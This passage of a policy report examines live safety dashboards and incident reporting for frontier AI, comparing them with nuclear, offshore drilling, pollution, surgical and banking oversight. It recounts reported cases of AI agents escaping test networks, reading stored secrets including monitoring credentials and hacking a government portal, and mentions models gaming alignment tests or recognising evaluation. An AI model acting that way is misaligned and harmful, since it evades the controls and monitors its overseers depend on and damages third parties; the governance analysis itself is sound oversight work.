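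That figure covers only the final stage of a response. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes how the model got past the network restrictions in September. Monitoring detected it and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. This caused confusion about whether it should stop at all, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room would shorten the time spent carrying out the stop, but it could not help staff who were unsure whether to order it.

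With a clear rule for the decision, the two together could save a lot of time. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the hacking tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. If OpenAI's newer 30-minute limit for showing that an alarm is false had applied and Control Room had been in place, the tests could have stopped at about 12:34, roughly two hours before the agents read the secrets.

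OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which agents use a model. Because each job is tied to a safety case, a company could in principle stop all the jobs that depend on a claim when that claim loses its support. A regulator would then see on the dashboard which claim had lost support and how many jobs had stopped as a result.

Control Room also refuses all requests if the system itself fails. This "fail-closed" design is sensible for research, where an outage wastes some time and computing power. It would suit a public service much less well, because a fault in one monitoring system could cut off millions of users. For a public service, a short grace period, like the twelve hours on the sample screen, is better unless the risk is immediate.

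CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, how many jobs it has stopped, or how many it stopped because of false alerts. A stopped job may also keep running without access to the model. A program the agent wrote earlier could still be running, so staff would have to look for such programs after the 35 seconds.

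### Alarms that nobody can assess

The most practical objection to sharing live data is that recipients would soon ignore it. A dashboard with dozens of indicators could easily produce a false alarm on more than a third of days, as calculated earlier. In June, OpenAI staff misjudged a real warning even though they knew their test environment. Officials who knew it less well and received alerts from several companies would probably do worse.

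Regulators could reduce this problem by receiving only events that meet a trigger and looking up the other readings when they want to investigate. Each company could also report how many of its alerts were false, so officials could tell whether a trigger was worth keeping. A limited number of false alarms is tolerable if someone answers each one, but that takes staff who understand the data.

Kolt and colleagues list four things a government recipient needs: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. The US testing centre, CAISI, has trouble with at least two. The Associated Press reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's small budget could hardly cover a round-the-clock rota of specialists.

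Reports differ on how much the centre could do in the middle of the year. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the centre was told in June to stop publishing assessments of models, but that staff were still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staffer, refers to reports of a stop-work order that prevented staff from even communicating with other agencies. If the second account is right, the centre could not have passed on an urgent warning at the time.

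A developer could send alerts to other bodies instead. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be the best recipients for information in their own fields. The better-funded British institute is another candidate, though it can't issue orders to an American company. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. Until they do, the centre's limited resources are a strong reason to start with a few triggers rather than a continuous feed.

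### Acting on provisional data

Early information is often wrong. When the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the Medicare breach, he said OpenAI's agents might also have interacted with three other government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister said those interactions appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. If the government had closed all four sites on the first day, it would have shut three unnecessarily.

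The right response to a doubtful alarm depends on its cost. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm that acting now would prevent, and C the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when pH > C, or

p > C/H

Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in would cause $50 million of damage and stopping one test for a day costs $100,000. A 0.2% chance that the alarm is real is then enough to justify stopping the test. Withdrawing a model from all its users might cost $500 million, which is too much to spend to prevent $50 million of damage even if the alarm is certainly real. If the possible harm were $10 billion, a 5% chance would be enough. Companies and officials can only guess at the harm from rare disasters, so the calculation won't settle every dispute, but it shows why a provisional alarm should usually lead first to a small measure that is easy to reverse.

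The US government took a much larger measure in June 2026 when, according to Hyperdimensional, it revoked public access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model at the time, because of security fears. It then apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Hyperdimensional, which notes that its commentary does not give OpenAI's view, accepts that the security concerns are legitimate. It objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get its model approved.

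The commentary also argues that each week of suspension is expensive, because developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. Anthropic had released Fable with strict safeguards and could have improved them by watching how people used the model, but most of that evidence stopped arriving once the government withdrew public access. The suspension would therefore have caused a dashboard's readings from ordinary use to expire one after another, leaving the claims that relied on them undetermined.

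A dashboard could have given officials better evidence than a general fear, and with agreed thresholds Anthropic would have known what it had to show. Without thresholds, a dashboard might have made matters worse, because officials looking for a reason to keep the model offline would always have found an amber indicator somewhere. Any rule for suspending a model should therefore require officials to state which claim has failed, what evidence would restore it and how the developer can collect that evidence in the meantime, for example through a red team or a limited release.

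Officials might also use the information for political purposes. In April, the White House asked the new head of the testing centre, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after a few days in the job. Some officials believed this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official cited by Reuters attributed the planned move of three senior staff to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

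A government might want to delay bad news as well as exploit it. In Australia, the tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready to. Sending the same alert to several bodies at once would make it harder for any of them to hide it or choose a convenient moment. It would also help if measures ended automatically unless someone published a reason to extend them. Neither protection would stop a government from acting outside the agreed triggers, as the American government did when it withdrew Fable without a published standard.

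## What happened when other industries sent live data to regulators or the public?

Regulators in several older industries receive safety data from companies while the work is going on, and publish some of it. The US nuclear regulator publishes indicators every three months but relies on live readings only in an emergency. The US offshore drilling regulator considered monitoring wells itself, but the companies still do the monitoring. In China, anyone can look up the hourly emissions of thousands of factories, yet about a third of those factories broke the legal limits in 2019.

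### Quarterly colours for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs something like a public safety dashboard. Every quarter, companies that operate reactors send it indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns and the results of emergency drills. NRC's *Plant by Plant Summaries* describe this reporting as voluntary. The NRC reviews the figures and posts each one with a colour. According to NRC's *ROP Framework*, green means performance is as expected, and white means it is outside the normal range but the plant still meets its safety objectives. Yellow means a small loss of safety margin, and red means a significant one.

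Every plant uses the same definitions. Shutdowns, for instance, are counted per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, so a plant that spent half the year closed for repairs doesn't look safer just because it ran less. The NRC also uses the colours to help decide what to do next. As results get worse, a plant moves through five levels of response, which can include meetings, extra inspections and, in the worst case, suspension of its licence.

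Under its earlier system, the NRC often imposed fines long after a violation, and the fines were much smaller than the cost of repairs. It now generally reserves fines for offences such as punishing workers who raise safety concerns or deliberately misreporting data. An AI regulator could sensibly copy this by fining developers for false readings, which would give them a reason to measure honestly. Fining them for every bad reading would give them a reason to measure less.

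The NRC stations inspectors at every plant, and its routine inspections verify the indicators that companies report and cover what those indicators don't measure. Embedded evaluators could do similar work at an AI company if they had enough access.

The thresholds would be harder to copy. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* explains that the NRC set the threshold between green and white at a level that 95% of reactors had outperformed in the past, and based most of the higher thresholds on risk. However, NRC's *Inspection Manual* notes that some indicators lack upper thresholds because the NRC couldn't tie them directly to risk data. On the NRC website, drill performance turns white below 90% and yellow below 70%, but has no red threshold.

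A threshold based on past performance works if there are many similar plants and most of them are safe enough. Stelling and colleagues found only twelve AI companies with safety policies to score, and 5% of twelve is less than one company. If all twelve had the same weakness, the threshold would rate them all green.

It is also hard to tell how much the colours have improved safety. The NRC itself says plants had been improving steadily for about a decade before it adopted the system, as the industry gained experience. The nuclear case shows that a regulator can run a public display for years and connect it to decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the display prevents accidents.

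### A separate link for nuclear emergencies

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) got its data by telephone. *Emergency Response Data System*, the NRC's current guidance on the system that replaced those calls, reports that routine readings took too long to pass on and contained too many errors, which experts wasted time correcting. At worst, the NRC could have given outdated advice to the officials responsible for protecting people nearby.

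Before designing a replacement, the NRC decided that its main job in an accident would be to monitor the operator and make sure that the operator recommended the right measures to protect the public. For that it needed data on the state of the reactor core and its coolant, conditions inside the containment building, the rate at which radioactivity was escaping, and the weather. The resulting list for a boiling-water reactor, one of the two main American types, has only 23 entries. The NRC first invited plants to volunteer, then announced that operating reactors would have to take part (NRC, 1991).

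The operator must start the link within an hour of declaring an emergency at "Alert" level or above. The plant's computer then sends readings directly to the NRC, each with a label that can mark it as validated, questionable or bad. Drill data goes to a separate server so that nobody mistakes it for real readings. Nearby states can view the same readings, so state and federal officials are less likely to work from different figures.

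The guidance also asks operators to choose the sensor with the widest range. A gauge that covers −5 to +100 pounds per square inch is better than one that covers −5 to +5, even if it is less accurate at normal pressure, because the narrower gauge would be useless in an accident. Many AI capability tests have the same limit as the narrow gauge. Once a model solves every task, the test can't measure how much more capable the next model is.

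The NRC has good reasons to keep this link separate from the quarterly indicators. The indicators describe how well a company runs its plant over months, and the NRC uses them to plan inspections, so a delay of a few weeks usually does little harm. Emergency readings go to officials trained to interpret them, who may use them to decide within hours whether people should evacuate. The public gets the quarterly indicators after the NRC has reviewed them.

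How quickly an accident could develop also matters. In 2015, the NRC let the owner of Vermont Yankee disconnect the link after the reactor had stopped producing power. VTDigger (2015) reports that the state of Vermont objected because spent fuel was still stored there. The NRC replied that an accident in a fuel pool would develop more slowly than one in a reactor and involve fewer readings.

By the same reasoning, different AI risks would need different channels. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk of biological misuse built up over months, so frequent reports might be enough. An agent that has escaped its test environment can break into another company's systems within days, so it would need something closer to the emergency link.

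The nuclear link depends on the operator recognising the emergency, a weakness that would be more serious in AI. OpenAI's staff misjudged the June warning before the Hugging Face attack, so a link that waited for them to declare an emergency would have stayed off. The NRC requires only the readings taken after the link starts, though it encourages plants to transmit all the time. An AI version should also send earlier records, since some of the most useful evidence in the OpenAI case was weeks old.

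### Who should watch an oil well?

In 2010, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) now regulates offshore safety. Its *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016) set new rules based partly on investigations of the accident, including requirements for real-time monitoring of wells.

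BSEE had also considered having its own staff watch the data. It asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how companies and officials should use remote monitoring. Their 2016 report, *Application of Remote Real-Time Monitoring to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, concluded that a BSEE monitoring centre for the Gulf was "not warranted" and would not be effective at the time, citing staffing, the law and the limits of the technology.

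The committee also couldn't recommend a standard list of readings, because wells differ in depth, geology and equipment, and companies had their own ways of monitoring them. It thought officials could make better use of the data to prepare for inspections, and that an industry committee that included BSEE should work out a minimum set of readings. Industry representatives told the committee that responsibility for decisions should stay on the rig. The committee noted that experts onshore could advise the crew, but it wanted clear procedures for raising a concern.

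Much of the committee's evidence came from the oil industry, which had an interest in keeping control of its data. Companies told the committee that remote monitoring made drilling safer and more efficient, but the findings don't include a measured fall in accidents. Still, the committee's doubts about staffing seem reasonable and apply even more strongly to the American AI testing centre.

The rules for companies also became more flexible. The 2015 draft, reproduced in the National Academies' *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Concerning Relevant Real-Time Monitoring Provisions*, would have required companies to send readings to a fixed place onshore, where qualified staff would watch them and stay in continuous contact with the rig. Companies would also have had to tell BSEE immediately if they lost any monitoring capability. BSEE later explained in *Real-Time Monitoring (RTM)* that each operator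 would write its own monitoring plan to suit its equipment and surroundings. BSEE then revised the monitoring provisions again in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019).

The current rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires companies to collect data automatically and continuously for floating rigs and some other high-risk wells. The data must cover the controls of the blowout preventer (the equipment that seals the well in an emergency), the fluid circulating in the well, and conditions at the bottom of the well. Companies must transmit the data as they collect it and give it to BSEE on request. In its plan, each company must also explain what it will do if monitoring fails and how it will tell BSEE about a significant or prolonged interruption.

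This arrangement would suit AI in some ways. A developer knows its own systems best, and a regulator with a right to the data doesn't need hundreds of people to watch it. But officials will rarely ask for data unless they have a reason to worry, so access on request also needs triggers. A drilling company has a strong incentive to watch its well because it may lose its own crew and rig if it misses a warning, whereas other organisations may suffer most of the damage when an AI agent escapes.

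Monitoring rules can also change with the government. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* records that the Trump administration loosened the 2016 rule in 2019 and the Biden administration revised it in 2023. A proposal from February 2026 would loosen it again, for example by giving companies 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer. If an AI dashboard existed only because of one agency's rule, its thresholds could change in the same way.

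### Violations that everyone could see

China offers the closest match to a live public dashboard. Its environment ministry automatically collects hourly emissions data from 24,620 major polluting plants, which produce more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Regulators and the public can see the data in real time on provincial websites. Officials therefore don't need a complaint to learn of a violation, but violations remain common.

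Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease*, tested whether complaints would make a difference. They randomly assigned the plants to treatment groups or a control group and, for eight months, checked each day which ones had broken a limit the day before. When a plant in a treatment group had done so, volunteers complained, either privately to the regulator or the company, or publicly on Weibo, a social media site similar to Twitter. The volunteers did not complain about plants in the control group.

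Private complaints reduced violations by about 25% compared with the control group. Public complaints with essentially the same wording reduced them by more than 60% and cut the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2%. Plants that had often broken the limits before the experiment accounted for most of the improvement.

In a further test, the researchers added ten "likes" and "shares" to some of the posts, which otherwise got fewer than one on average. Regulators became 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant. Buntaine and colleagues suggest in their published abstract that public complaints made officials worry less about economic growth and more about public unrest.

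The researchers tested whether regulators had just moved their attention from other plants to the ones that drew complaints. They put 95% of plants in some cities into the treatment groups, and 70% in others. Plants in the control group didn't get worse in the cities with more complaints. Sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was 3.5% lower in those cities, though the evidence for this result is weaker.

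The experiment shows that live data can have a much larger effect when someone reads it and complains. It doesn't show the effect of publication alone, because the control group's data was public too. An AI dashboard would probably also need people to read and respond to its data, such as journalists or researchers who check it every day and ask officials what they plan to do about a breach.

The effect may not be the same size for AI. A Chinese plant that exceeds a legal limit has clearly broken a rule, and the local regulator can fine it. Few AI indicators have a legal limit. An American agency may also worry less about unrest than a Chinese regulator does, or worry more about the White House.

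### What changed when machines reported the pollution

The experiment relied on monitors that reported automatically. Chinese city officials used to have more control over air quality figures, even though the central government wanted to use those figures to check on the officials. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) puts the switch to an automatic system in 2014.

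Cities switched on different days, which allowed Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) to compare reports just before and just after each switch. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* presents 654 such comparisons. Real pollution would not be expected to jump on the day of the switch, but reported levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to ten micrometres across) immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had shown only about 74% of the true level (1 ÷ 1.35).

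New instruments might have produced some of the increase. However, an earlier version of the study by Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities, which a change of equipment alone wouldn't explain. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, so the false figures had probably led some people to protect themselves too little.

This is a strong warning against AI dashboards that developers fill in by hand. Automation would remove one opportunity to alter the numbers, but others would remain. A city can't easily control the air around a monitor, whereas an AI developer may choose the test, the grader and the version of the model. Technical protection against tampering would help secure results as they are sent, but would help less with the choice of what to test.

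### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Accurate measurements can still encourage bad decisions. In December 1990, New York began publishing how many patients died after coronary bypass surgery at each hospital, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania first published figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. The states adjusted the results for how ill the patients were, but surgeons often knew things about a patient that the data didn't include.

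In an invented example, a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very ill ones, of whom 10% die. The expected death rate for the surgeon's operations is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away 15 of the very ill patients, it falls to about 1.5%. But if 20% of those 15 would die without surgery, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 2.8 to 4.3. The surgeon's report card would improve even though more patients died, unless the state could tell how ill the patients turned away were.

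*Is More Information Better* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this effect in national data on elderly patients from 1987 to 1994, comparing trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. It studied everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, as well as patients who had bypass surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons couldn't remove the sickest patients from that group by refusing to operate.

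The report cards' one clear benefit was that they matched patients better with hospitals. But they also shifted surgery towards healthier patients, raised costs and led to worse health, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

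Other researchers had found large improvements in New York. Dranove and colleagues say these earlier studies looked only at patients who had the operation, and so could have missed harm to those who didn't. Their own data ends in 1994, so it can't rule out later improvements in care.

Small samples made the incentive worse. If a surgeon operates on 100 patients a year and each has a 2% chance of dying, at least five will die in about one year in twenty through bad luck alone. A cautious surgeon might avoid difficult cases to protect his reputation, even if the adjustment for illness were right on average.

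AI developers could improve their indicators in similar ways. They could hire a less skilled red team, or make the model refuse almost any question about biology, which would raise the blocking rate but frustrate legitimate researchers. The method Dranove and colleagues used suggests that the dashboard should report on all relevant activity, including abandoned tests and harmless requests that the model refused, so that a developer can't improve its results by leaving out difficult cases.

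Keeping the figures private might reduce this temptation, but could also remove the benefit. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post on this research, concludes that patient selection and quality improvement both appear only when report cards are public. In the Chinese experiment, private pressure had a smaller but still useful effect. Public indicators therefore need to be hard to game, while a regulator can see rougher figures in private.

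### Why banks publish some results and not others

Bank examiners in the United States give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5. News of a bad rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and the bank might then fail even if it could have fixed the problem. Confidentiality also makes it easier for bank managers to discuss weaknesses openly.

The Federal Reserve publishes stress-test results that estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. Every bank faces the same basic scenario, so readers can compare the results. An examiner's rating depends more on judgement and on private information about the bank's management.

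The need for open discussion carries over to AI, but the fear of a bank run doesn't carry over well, since a model doesn't become more dangerous when worried customers leave. A regulator could publish how every developer's model performed on the same test while keeping its opinion of each company's safety staff confidential.

### What AI is missing

Live data was most useful when people agreed on what to measure, the company or official under scrutiny couldn't easily alter the data, and someone had the power and a reason to act on it. The table applies these conditions to the main cases and to the AI dashboard proposed here.

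| Case | Agreed measurement? | Protection against misleading data | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear indicators | Yes | Inspectors verify the figures | NRC, up to suspending the licence |
| Nuclear emergency link | Yes, for each type of reactor | Automatic transfer, with quality labels | Operator and public officials |
| Offshore wells | No standard list in 2016 | Independent automatic system | Rig crew; BSEE can request the data |
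| Chinese factories | Yes, legal limits | Automatic hourly readings | Local regulators, especially under public pressure |
| Surgeons' report cards | Partly; the adjustment for illness was incomplete | Weak against the selection of patients | Patients and the doctors who refer them |
| AI dashboard | For very few indicators | Developers would produce most readings | Developers; regulators' powers vary |

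Agreement on measurements may be the hardest condition for AI to meet. Nuclear plants all count shutdowns in the same way, whereas AI developers and regulators have no common definition of an incident. Nuclear engineers also know roughly how pressure, temperature and coolant levels relate to core damage, but nobody knows which readings would reliably show that an AI model was about to cause serious harm. Unlike a reactor, a model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

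Some AI measurements are closer to emissions data. A developer can measure how often an agent reached a forbidden network, what share of its agents' work it monitored, and how many minutes passed between an alert and the agent being stopped. Regulators could define these measurements the same way for every company, and computers could record most of them. They provide little evidence about whether the assistant has given a novice a new way to obtain a biological weapon, so the dashboard should present them only as evidence about how well the developer controls its agents.

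It will also take longer to learn whether an AI dashboard works, because there are only a dozen or so leading AI developers, whereas Buntaine and colleagues could compare thousands of factories. A regulator could randomise its response to minor breaches, publicising some and raising others privately with the company, and compare how quickly developers fixed the problem. Serious breaches would have to be excluded, because warnings about them should not be delayed for the sake of a study.

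## Who should see what, and what could disclosure endanger?

The sample screen shows a duty officer that a log feed has failed and that nobody has tested the classifiers against a newly posted jailbreak. Those two entries would be just as useful to anyone hoping to misuse the assistant. A shared dashboard therefore needs access tiers, so that each audience sees only part of it. The main audiences are the developer's board, its regulator, other developers, vetted researchers and the public.

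### What an attacker could learn

A live list of failing safeguards shows attackers where and when to strike. Suppose a developer's classifiers have a gap for 11 days in a year. An attacker who tries on a random day has about a 3% chance (11 ÷ 365) of finding it open. One who reads about the gap as soon as it opens can try that same day, so he is about 33 times as likely to find it open. Publishing the entry only after the repair would remove this advantage. Secrecy helps much less once a jailbreak is circulating on social media, although it still keeps attackers from knowing whether the developer has tested that jailbreak.

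Precise live numbers can help attackers even when every safeguard works. Some monitors flag a request without telling the user. If a public dashboard showed the number of flagged requests each minute, an attacker could send a large batch, watch whether the number jumped, and reword the requests until it stayed flat. A weekly total would hide the batch among everyone else's requests.

Dangerous-capability results can also guide misuse, especially when developers report them task by task. A criminal learns little from an overall hacking score that he couldn't learn by using the model for an afternoon. But in their biosecurity example, Kolt and colleagues would have developers report, among other things, whether a model can explain how to acquire a controlled pathogen and whether it can help turn one into a weapon. A full set of answers would show a would-be attacker where the model could replace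 an expert and where he would still need one.

Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which could inflate their scores. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of new prohibited requests but has learned to block every published one. If half the test requests are public, it will score 95%. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, counts keeping test data out of training as one sign of a sound evaluation. It mentions canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that mark a file as a test so that developers can filter it out. They work only if every developer filters for them and nobody copies the questions without the marker. It is safer to publish the method and some retired questions, and keep the current ones private.

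### Incident records and government files

An incident report can identify the people harmed and reveal the weakness that led to the harm. Under the Code, companies should tell the EU AI Office who the victims were, what inputs and outputs led to the incident, and which safeguards failed, subject to redactions that other EU law requires. One file might contain both a victim's details and a working jailbreak. Officials need the inputs to check that the fix works, but they rarely need a victim's name. For the public, the date, kind of harm, severity and affected claim would usually be enough. Even these could identify someone if the incident involved, say, the only hospital in a small town.

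A regulator that stored live feeds from every frontier developer would hold information about all their current weaknesses in one place. A foreign intelligence service would probably find that more attractive than any one company's records. The regulator could reduce the risk by storing less. Under the Code, companies keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and supply them when the AI Office asks. A dashboard could similarly send officials the status of each claim while the details stay with the developer. However, officials would need some of those details in advance, because a company might be slow to supply them in an emergency.

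Other agencies may also want the data. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) restricts access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. That list doesn't mention users' privacy. The police might reasonably want to know who sent a prohibited request, but users and developers should know beforehand whether a safety regulator will hand over such records.

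### What the law lets developers withhold

California's *SB 53* lets AI developers redact information from the documents it requires them to publish if this is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document may face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue for it.

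This would be a good model for withheld fields on a dashboard. A field might read "withheld: cybersecurity", and an investigator could recover the original years later. The weakness is that the developer initially decides what is necessary to withhold, and readers can't see the evidence for that decision.

The European rules give more information to regulators and less to the public. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe a system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. The authorities receive the most, companies that build on a model receive what they need, and the public receives information such as a summary of the training content. Under the Code, a company publishes a summary of its model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the risk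 assessment and safeguards at a high level, and the company may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's rules, the Code's publication measure doesn't require companies to mark or explain what they removed.

Under the European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the explanatory text at the start of the AI Act, everyone involved in applying the Act should keep the information they obtain confidential. It lists several interests to protect, including trade secrets, intellectual property, national security, criminal proceedings and the effective implementation of the Act, and these can conflict. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the Act's confidentiality article, Article 78, creates an imbalance in practice, and calls for reforms to give regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. Withholding information from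 the public is easier to defend if the regulator can see everything it needs.

### Records that could end up in court

A dashboard is also a dated record of what a company knew. In the reconstruction of the Hugging Face case, the dashboard would have marked the claim that agents stay inside the test environment as refuted on 5 July, six days before the attack. A victim's lawyer could use that entry to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger. An entry two days later, in which a named manager marked the claim as supported again, might be even more damaging.

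Kolt and colleagues expect some developers to fear such liability. They also warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter companies from testing rigorously. Staff could discuss awkward findings by phone instead of writing them down, or describe a near miss as routine. Expiry dates would help, because a company that stopped testing would lose support for its claims. But they work only for tests already on the dashboard, so a company could still avoid looking for new problems.

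Kolt and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. Environmental and financial regulation already have similar protections. If the protection were too broad, a company might escape responsibility for negligence simply by reporting it. A narrower rule could stop victims from using the dashboard entry itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other records. The company would lose that protection if it reported late or falsely. SB 53 has a more limited exception. Its ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. This would protect a company that made an honest mistake on a dashboard, but not one that accurately admitted its safeguard failed.

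If the developer is publicly traded, a change in the status of its top claim could move its share price. Officials or researchers who saw the change before investors did would probably have to accept limits on trading. The company would also need to keep its statements to shareholders consistent with the dashboard.

Freedom-of-information requests could undo the tiers. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblower reports from public-records requests. A continuous feed that the law doesn't require might not fit any of these categories, so a journalist or a competitor could ask for it. Lawmakers could extend the exemption, but the digest of the State of California's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the state constitution requires them to explain what interest a limit on public access protects. It would be sensible to exempt the readings but not the officials' responses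 to them, since an agency could hide its own failure to act if its responses were exempt too.

### A possible set of tiers

The scheme by Kolt and colleagues has no tier for the general public. Independent experts would receive safety information only if they know a relevant field, are good at spotting how someone might exploit a system, and can keep information secure.

Kolt and colleagues sort information largely by commercial sensitivity, which doesn't always match how dangerous it would be to disclose. In their cybersecurity example, only governments see the list of hardware a company uses for training, but other developers and experts join them in seeing the results of penetration tests, which are attempts to break into the company's systems to find weaknesses. Those results are much more dangerous than the hardware list until the company has fixed the weaknesses. Kolt and colleagues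 admit that their categories overlap and don't claim to have defined the boundary precisely.

They also suggest that a developer could send dangerous-capability findings only to selected government bodies. It could remove its name from potentially damaging reports to other developers and experts, while governments with good enough security would still see who sent the reports. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may be able to identify a company from the tests it ran. This would often be easy because there are so few leading developers.

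The table below adds a public tier and gives more weight to how attackers could use each field. It is an example for ordinary weeks, and the urgent warnings described earlier would override it.

**Illustration: access tiers for a live safety case dashboard**

| Field | Developer's board | Regulator | Other developers | Vetted researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and permitted uses | Live | Live | Live | Live | Live |
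| Wording of claims, thresholds and changes to them | Live | Live | Live | Live | Live |
| Status of the top claim | Live | Live | Weekly | Weekly | Weekly |
| Status of lower claims; open defeaters | Live | Live | If they may share the problem | After repair, or 30 days at most | After repair, or 60 days at most |
| Safeguard readings | Live | Live | Monthly, in bands | Weekly, with sample sizes | Monthly, in bands |
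| Dangerous-capability results | Full | Full, for specialist staff | Overall level | By task, in their own field | Overall level |
| Current test questions | On request | Inspection at the developer's office | None | Inspection at the developer's office | Method and retired questions |
| Security weaknesses | Live | Live status; details on request | If they may share the weakness | After repair | Audited level, once a year |
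| Incidents and near misses | Full, without users' names | Full; names only if needed | Cause and repair | Anonymous records | Date, kind, severity and affected claim, after repair |
| Missing data | Live | Live | None | Weekly | Monthly share of time without data |
| Accountable owner | Name and number | Name and number | Contact for urgent warnings | Job title | Job title |

Everyone can see the wording of the claims and the thresholds, because attackers gain little from them. Publishing them would also let outsiders notice if a company quietly weakened a commitment. An owner's name and phone number are useful to an official who needs to call someone at night, but the public could hold the company to account with only a job title. Publishing the name and number would help someone harass the head of safeguards, or impersonate them to get a restriction lifted.

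The board would see almost everything because its members have to oversee the company's decisions, though they don't need users' names. Other developers would see fewer readings than researchers would. These developers mainly need to know whether their own systems share a fault, and a detailed feed could reveal trade secrets.

The most debatable choice is to show the public the top claim's status weekly. Attackers would learn that something was wrong, though not what, and might try harder that week. But if the public saw the status only after a repair, a claim could stay unsupported for months without anyone outside the company and the regulator knowing. For the lower claims, the final deadlines of 30 and 60 days prevent a company from keeping a defeater secret indefinitely by leaving it "under repair". The regulator could extend a deadline if publication would be dangerous, but it should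 have to announce the extension publicly.

### Delay, totals and bands

Delaying publication, publishing only totals and giving bands instead of exact figures protect different things. Delay preserves all the detail and works for a weakness the developer can fix before publication. It doesn't work for test questions or instructions for making a pathogen, which may be just as harmful to release a year later. Users also can't protect themselves from a problem they don't know about, so anyone who needs to change a password or stop using a service should be told immediately.

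Publishing only incident totals protects individual users and companies, but readers can no longer connect an incident with the claim it affects. Totals also offer little anonymity in a small industry. If a regulator reports 14 incidents among 12 developers, and 11 of them publish their own figures, which add up to 9, anyone can work out that the remaining developer had 5.

Bands, such as "at least 99% blocked", make it harder for attackers to use a reading as feedback, but they can conceal a serious decline. If the blocking rate falls from 99.9% to 99.1%, the reading stays in the same band while the share of requests that get through rises ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%. Attackers can also learn from a change of band if it appears immediately. The table therefore combines bands with monthly publication, and gives researchers the sample sizes and figures they would need to see the decline.

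### The case for publishing the evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a strong case for giving the public much more information than the table does. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, is mainly concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI. She argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them. She also argues that the companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

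Cotra concludes that it is too early to focus on verifying claims, and that companies and outside investigators should first produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

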